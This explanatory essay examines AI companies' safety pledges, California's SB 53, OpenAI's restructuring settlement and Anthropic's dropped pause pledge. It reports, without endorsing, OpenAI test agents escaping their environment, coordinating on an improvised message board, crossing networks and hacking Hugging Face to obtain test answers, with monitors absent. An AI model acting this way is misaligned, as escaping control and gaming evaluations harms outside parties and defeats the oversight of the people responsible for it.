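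Under the reporting commitment, companies promised a report on every significant new model they released publicly. Each report was to include the safety evaluations they had run, the model's main limitations, its effects on social risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing one, and it had no deadline. The companies intended all eight commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

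Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The reporting commitment became seven indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator describes. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the full group of four settled the rest by discussion.

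The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months can hardly explain the gap. Six of the seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six had the highest scores. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, the same as the lowest score in the September group. The early signatories probably did better because most of them were large AI developers that already published a lot about their models.

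Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but it is inflated because companies that made no such models received full marks.

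A company could score zero without breaking its word, because only the reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did things that contradicted it. OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research even though its Superalignment team broke up during the period they examined, and press reports about the team's missing compute could not count against it.

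The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms inside and outside an industry programme, but Wang and colleagues had no such comparison group. They recommend that future pledges require companies to publish what they did to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after signing.

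### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. The White House commitments almost certainly covered the model, because Google presented it as its most capable. In October 2023 Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct that included public reporting of capabilities and limitations. At Seoul in May 2024 it had promised to be open about its safety testing and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved.

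Google told the two reporters on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer their questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, which one governance expert called "meager". A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first gained access (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

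Google had labelled the early version of the model a preview, and in May it said that the detailed report would come with the final version. This was a narrow reading of its pledges, with some support in the White House text, which sets no deadline. But people need a safety report when they start using a model, and anyone could use the preview from March.

Other companies were also falling short. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That argument fits the White House wording, which exempted models weaker than a company's best. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but critics found it lacking in detail.

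In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Its volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign, and 60 British parliamentarians had done so by publication. The number later rose to 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for its future safety reports. They also asked it to state, for every release, which government agencies and independent testers had taken part in testing and when.

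Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, check its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This left unclear when the institute had tested the model. According to press coverage of the letter, the institute had received no access before the release. Google's statement, as Nolan quotes it, also gave no timetable for later reports.

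The chance of exposure, *p*, was close to one here, because everyone could see that the report was missing. Google still seems to have faced few consequences. The parliamentarians could embarrass the company but could not enforce a pledge against it. The US government could have done more, but the Trump administration had signalled a lighter approach to AI regulation. There is also no sign that customers left or that staff protested in large numbers. A pledge that is easy to check can still fail if nobody with power over the company cares enough to act.

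Google's later record looks mixed. In February 2026 it published documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro along with the model. But Gallagher reported that when Google updated its Deep Think mode a week earlier, it at first relied on evaluations of an older model. Any improvement is hard to credit to the letter, because by then California law required a report at release.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500m in the previous year.

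A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company sets and tests its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company before anyone else has access to them.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Each company, rather than the legislature, sets the thresholds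 in its framework, and the state can penalise the company for breaking its own rules.

The Act also turned the promise to publish a report on each model into a duty, with some differences from the 2023 commitment.

| | White House commitment, September 2023 | SB 53, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Significant public releases more powerful than the company's current best | New frontier models and substantially modified versions |
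| Deadline | None | Before or at deployment |
| Risks to report | Dangerous capabilities, limitations, social risks such as bias | Catastrophic risks |
| Outside testing | Companies to disclose their testing procedures | Companies to state how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1m per violation |

If these rules had applied in March 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google could not easily have waited until the final version to make its disclosures. Under the Act, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use. The Act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but a preview open to everyone would be hard to fit into that exception.

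In 2023, companies promised to report on bias and other social effects, but the law doesn't require this. They also said their commitments would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A company that wanted to drop the wider promise could now argue that such regulations are in force, at least in California.

Much of what companies must tell the state stays confidential. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

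### Penalties and revisions

A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for this penalty, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An analysis by the California Legislature records that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

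These amounts are tiny for the companies concerned. The invented firm described earlier would lose $20bn by delaying a model as its pledge requires. A $1m fine is 0.005% of that, and fines for a hundred separate violations would total only 0.5%. The Act can deter such a firm only through consequences other than fines. An official accusation of lawbreaking is likely to worry customers and investors more than a watchdog's complaint about a voluntary policy. Litigation can also expose internal documents, making outsiders more likely to learn of later breaches.

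The California Legislature let companies change their frameworks without approval, even to replace a strict rule with a weaker one. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The Act was already in force when Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026, so Anthropic had to explain the change but did not have to keep the pledge.

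The 30 days also appear to run from the date of the change, so a company could perhaps relax a safeguard, release a model under the weaker safeguard and publish its reasons a few weeks later. This would be risky, because the report due at release must describe the steps the company took to meet its framework, and an attentive reader might notice that one was missing.

The Act gives companies a further reason to revise a pledge instead of breaching it, because a breach can now bring a fine and an official accusation, while a revision requires only some extra paperwork. It may also discourage precise promises, since a company that promises to run a named test within a fixed number of days now risks a penalty for missing the date, a risk that is much lower if it promises only "appropriate" testing. However, the duty to publish a justification makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, and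 it gives staff and journalists a stated rationale they can challenge.

### Who can report a breach

The California Legislature gave special protection to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

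Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for accusations against themselves. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

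These rules give some employees part of what the signatories of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter wanted. A company can no longer legally use exit terms like OpenAI's to stop safety staff from warning the authorities. But the Act does not protect people who take their concerns to the press, which is how the public learned about both the exit terms and the missing compute. The definition of a covered employee may well exclude people who train or sell models, and legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it.

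Other employees may still benefit indirectly. California already protected employees who reported suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but this was little help while many of the risks that worried staff were legal. A large developer that skips a test required by its framework now breaks the law, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports it can probably rely on the older protection.

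OpenAI's compute pledge would be a harder case because the company made it in an announcement, and the duty of compliance covers only the safety framework. An employee would have to argue that OpenAI had made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the Act also prohibits.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after the Act took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put misalignment safeguards in place before the release, and so had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

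OpenAI still argued that only models able to work autonomously over long periods needed the safeguards. It said it had clarified the ambiguous wording in the safety report it released with the model. The tests it used in place of a definitive measure had not shown long-term autonomy, and its internal experts agreed.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, because a less advanced predecessor had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and, like the analysts Gallagher cites, found them unambiguous.

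OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity and autonomy abilities differently. It wrote in the safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but applied the classification anyway as a precaution. It also lacked definitive evidence about autonomy, but concluded that the model did not have the ability, so it did not have to apply the extra safeguards. The substitute tests may well have justified that conclusion, but only OpenAI could judge how good they were.

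A court would first have to decide what the framework required. If the wording is ambiguous, a judge might accept OpenAI's reading and find no breach. If the wording is clear, OpenAI's good faith may not help much. The Act's good-faith exception applies to false or misleading statements, and the Act has no similar exception for failing to comply with a framework. An honest mistake could therefore excuse OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but not the missing safeguards.

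The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No official action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can write whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the current version and doesn't lie about it.

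OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for a stronger version. According to Fortune (2026), one expert thought this could protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors, and could help it show regulators and investors that it favoured safe development, which it had recently given them reason to doubt.

### Deceptive safety claims

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to KQED, OpenAI said the agents moved between machines on its research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test they were taking.

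SB 53's reporting rules are a poor fit for an incident like this. Most incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, whereas this one involved a break-in to computer systems. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack qualified.

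As part of an investigation, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A company spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). When Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, his office said the company had not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

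The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI discovered the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, after ignoring or missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

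California's lawsuit asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since the attack.

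A deception claim can cover safety statements outside a company's framework. For that part of his case, Bonta needs to show only that OpenAI misled the public about watching its agents constantly, not that it had a legal duty to do so. The financial risk is also harder to dismiss, since a court could in principle order OpenAI to surrender far more than $1m. Florida had taken a related approach in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Altman over what it called deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

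The federal equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company's false claim that it tests every model before release could meet this standard. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to buyers, which could be difficult if most customers choose a chatbot for its price and abilities.

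An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, places the inquiry within a wider increase in official scrutiny of AI companies' cybersecurity. The agency has not said publicly which statements or practices it is examining, so there is no basis yet for treating the inquiry as an attempt to enforce safety pledges. Political signals were mixed. The day before the confirmation, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies had signed a new set of voluntary safety standards, but in 2025 he had signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

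A regulator would find it hard to use deception law against a company that revises its pledge openly. If the company announces that it will no longer pause training when its safeguards fall short, later customers know this when they buy. Customers and employees who relied on the old promise may have a complaint if it was false when they relied on it, but deception law does not generally require a company to keep making the same promise.

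## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general of California and Delaware

Regulators' goodwill matters most to a company that needs their permission. OpenAI needed that permission until October 2025, because it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop it. OpenAI gave up its original plan and accepted 20 conditions, several of them about safety.

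### The promises OpenAI wanted to leave behind

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 to benefit society by making its research public and free of royalties, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for building models. Microsoft initially invested $1bn and had invested more than $13bn by 2024. OpenAI capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board.

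OpenAI also reserved for its nonprofit the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

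Investors put $6.6bn into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned itself into a business with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have met this condition. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. The board of such a corporation must consider society's interests as well as those of shareholders, but it decides how to weigh them. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special say over safety.

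A company can usually revise a voluntary promise without anyone's approval, but OpenAI could not because it had made its founding promises as a charity.

### Why two state officials could stand in the way

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. State attorneys general act for its beneficiaries because they are usually too scattered to sue, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. The legal basis in California, according to the recitals of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. This covers charities incorporated elsewhere that do business in the state. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general also oversees charities.

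Either attorney general could have sued to keep the nonprofit from giving up control. A lawsuit might have frightened investors away even if OpenAI eventually won.

Private critics had less leverage than the attorneys general. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over the conversion, but in May 2026 an advisory jury cleared OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching the charitable trust (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict is only weak evidence that the attorneys general would also have lost, since OpenAI had accepted their conditions by then.

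### From the first letters to the settlement

When the dispute ended, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans. That would put the start of the inquiry in about spring 2024, well before OpenAI made its plan public. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also investigated.

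In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that removing the nonprofit's control would betray the mission and that OpenAI had used that control to attract recruits. The same month, a campaign called Not For Private Gain published an open letter urging both attorneys general to stop the restructuring. The letter's signatories included former OpenAI staff, legal scholars and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

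On 5 May OpenAI abandoned the central part of the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. It attributed the decision to talks with the two attorneys general's offices and with civic leaders. It still planned to remove the caps on profits, and the campaign sent further objections a week later.

OpenAI retreated soon after the letter, but the officials had been investigating for a year by then, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. It probably gave them arguments and made their position somewhat easier to defend in public, but their power to block the deal did not come from the campaign. A few months later, sixty British parliamentarians wrote to Google DeepMind about its missing safety report and got little in return, because Google needed nothing from them.

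OpenAI also had some bargaining power. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California if the talks failed, though the company denied planning to leave. Moving would not have removed Delaware's authority, but it would have hurt California. According to the memorandum, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs in the state and contributes more than $1bn a year to its economy. When Bonta announced the settlement, he listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California as one of the concessions he had won.

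OpenAI gave formal notice of its revised deal on 10 and 13 October and signed the memorandum on 27 October. The next day, both attorneys general said they would not object (Castanet, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*), and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### What OpenAI conceded on safety

Under the memorandum, when directors of the new corporation decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. They can still weigh profit against the mission on other matters, such as lobbying.

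The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who review how OpenAI develops and releases models, stays part of the nonprofit. The corporation agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Pause pledges, by contrast, usually take effect only when a test result crosses a threshold.

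The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its members. Within a year, OpenAI also had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a material reduction in its own special rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these proposals at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with his office every quarter. The corporation must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

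Jennings obtained largely the same terms in Delaware's Statement of No Objection, but only California set conditions about OpenAI staying in the state. An attorney in her office called the corporation's adoption of the Charter "one of the key concessions", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

### Who can enforce the concessions

Unlike an ordinary safety pledge, these terms are part of an agreement that OpenAI signed with California. The state's attorney general can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general can go to court over her own terms. Both attorneys general can also act against directors of the nonprofit who neglect its mission. *Not For Private Gain* argues that this would include a committee that allowed the release of a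 dangerous model for commercial reasons.

The nonprofit can enforce the committee's approval right because that right rests on its contract with the corporation. It can also dismiss the corporation's directors. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so they would mostly be enforcing the contract against themselves. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, and investors could use that vote against a director who put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

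Employees, customers and members of the public have no right to sue under the memorandum, which applies only to its two parties. They could complain to the attorney general, who would decide whether to act. The memorandum sets no fines, so he would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply.

The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it is weaker still. OpenAI must publish the Charter, but it did not write the promise into the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and *Not For Private Gain* concludes that the promise is not legally binding.

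### The critics' assessment after nearly a year

Lawyers and campaigners from two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, checked each condition in September 2026. Writing under the campaign's name, Not For Private Gain (2026), they rated OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant on most of them. They had opposed the restructuring. They relied on public evidence, so a rating of presumably compliant often means that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the condition.

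The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from Musk's trial, where Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that it had also caused delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. The directors therefore appear to have used their power to stop a release, but outsiders cannot tell how much the delays hurt the company without knowing which models the committee delayed or for how long.

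The critics rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on putting the mission first, and their evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack. The evaluations involved ran without the monitors that read models' reasoning.

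These facts suggest carelessness, but they do not establish a breach of the memorandum. The duty to consider only the mission falls on directors, and staff decided to keep the evaluation running. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. The committee's power is also less clear here, because the agents escaped during testing, and the memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development but mentions halting only the release of a model. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that might show how far the committee's authority extends. It did say the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

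The critics also doubted that the nonprofit had the resources to supervise the corporation. The corporation must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably requires, but the critics found no public evidence that anyone had been assigned to support the committee, whose members all serve part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Any lack of support may reflect unwillingness among the nonprofit's directors more than a breach of the corporation's duty, since the corporation has little to provide if the directors do not ask.

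According to critics, six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Three of the six run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A majority of the corporation's directors must be independent, but under the memorandum the corporation's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

OpenAI met one outstanding condition on 9 September, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another advocates' assessment, notes that he arrived about six weeks before the deadline and that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors do not also sit on the corporation's board. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on a tax form covering 2024,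 but the memorandum protects the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain says has not changed since the restructuring.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. OpenAI risks fines if it breaks this framework. The critics also point out that the new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger, and that it largely covers models released to outsiders. The promises most relevant to the Hugging Face attack may therefore be in the Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce.

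OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, specified no safeguards for the Critical level. The company then placed its Astra model at that level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI accepts that such a model needs stronger safeguards, and it had promised in August to update the framework. Critics reply that it should have written the rules before it needed them.

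Bonta sued in November over the Hugging Face attack. He named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the corporation in the California Department of Justice's complaint, and alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own internal policies. He can pursue his unfair competition and nuisance claims without proving a breach of the memorandum. OpenAI told CBS News that it took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with his office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

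### Did the officials gain anything?

OpenAI got its restructuring, and the attorneys general may have gained little of substance. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a major loss for the public. Its comparison of OpenAI's old structure, the first plan and the final settlement helps assess how much the attorneys general gained.

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
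|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholding | Appoints directors and has approval rights on safety and security |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Through the nonprofit | None | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the conditions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
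| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The right baseline for judging what the attorneys general achieved through pressure is the plan OpenAI would have carried out if nobody had objected. Compared with that plan, they saved the nonprofit's authority over safety and their own means of supervising it. The public still lost a great deal compared with the old structure.

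The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130bn, which implies a total value of $500bn. At that value, the 9–19% stake in the reported plan would have been worth $45–95bn, so the nonprofit received roughly $35–85bn more. The officials cannot take credit for all of this, because Musk and the campaign were pressing in the same direction, and the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps.

The rival view is stronger on how the conditions affected OpenAI's business. Investors got uncapped shares, and two months later SoftBank completed a $41bn investment. The committee already existed, and the memorandum largely preserved its current practice. The officials had a threat that could have cost OpenAI tens of billions of dollars, and they used it mostly to keep a safeguard that OpenAI had planned to remove. OpenAI had good reason to accept the conditions, since it gained far more from permission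 to restructure than it gave up.

### Leverage after permission

Bonta cannot easily take his permission back. He agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved his other rights. If he found that the company had concealed something important, he could argue that his promise no longer held. A judge would still be reluctant to undo the restructuring now that investors have bought shares at far higher valuations. The 21 days' notice of major changes helps him more because it gives him time to sue, though it does not let him veto them.

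OpenAI's relationship with California's attorney general appears to have changed considerably since the restructuring negotiations, when the company had to answer his questions to his satisfaction. A year later, he alleges in the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

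The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the total would be at most $400,000. It might instead count violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled. Surrendering profits, or obeying a court order to change how it tests its models, could cost OpenAI more than the fines.

California also has more to lose financially from restraining OpenAI than it did before. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies attracted $366bn of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI, but it may still affect how hard the state pushes for remedies that would slow the company down.

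OpenAI would have to ask for permission again to list on the stock market, this time from the SEC. Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans* reports that OpenAI confidentially submitted its IPO proposal in June 2026. The company now expects to list in 2027, and it has had trouble raising private money in the meantime. Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that it had raised less than half of the $30bn it first wanted, at a valuation of $1.25tn. OpenAI therefore has good reason to settle a state lawsuit before it offers shares to the public, which gives Bonta back some of his leverage.

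The SEC's review would do less for safety, because the agency checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know, not whether its models are safe. In May 2026, ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that they were concerned about Altman's financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI and the risk to state pension funds that would have to buy the shares.

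After a listing, shareholders could sue if OpenAI misled them about safety and the share price fell when the truth came out. But they would have bought the shares to make money, and most would gain from a faster release as long as nothing went wrong. Enforcement of OpenAI's safety pledges would then depend largely on whether the nonprofit kept its special shares and the committee kept its contract. If the listing required OpenAI to weaken the rights attached to those shares, the nonprofit would have to notify Bonta's office at least 21 days before agreeing, and Bonta could go to court while the company was waiting for its investors' money.

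## Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, February 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, needed only its own board's approval to withdraw its pause pledge, whereas OpenAI could not drop its founding promises without satisfying two state officials. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer commits it to stop whenever its safeguards fall short. It announced the new policy itself and gave its reasons, so nobody had to uncover the change and *p*, in the terms used earlier, was one. The only question was how heavily staff, customers and officials would penalise the company.

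### The pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level set out the protections the company would need for models that posed a given degree of danger. Anthropic (2023) wrote that following this scheme meant "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements.

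Anthropic defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, which closed a loophole. When it measured how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk. It wrote that the fact that those models were dangerous "does not mean it is acceptable" for its own to be.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI policy institute GovAI, describes how the exceptions grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer seemed about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 it adopted a broader clause.

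That clause appears in a footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It applies if another developer has passed, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

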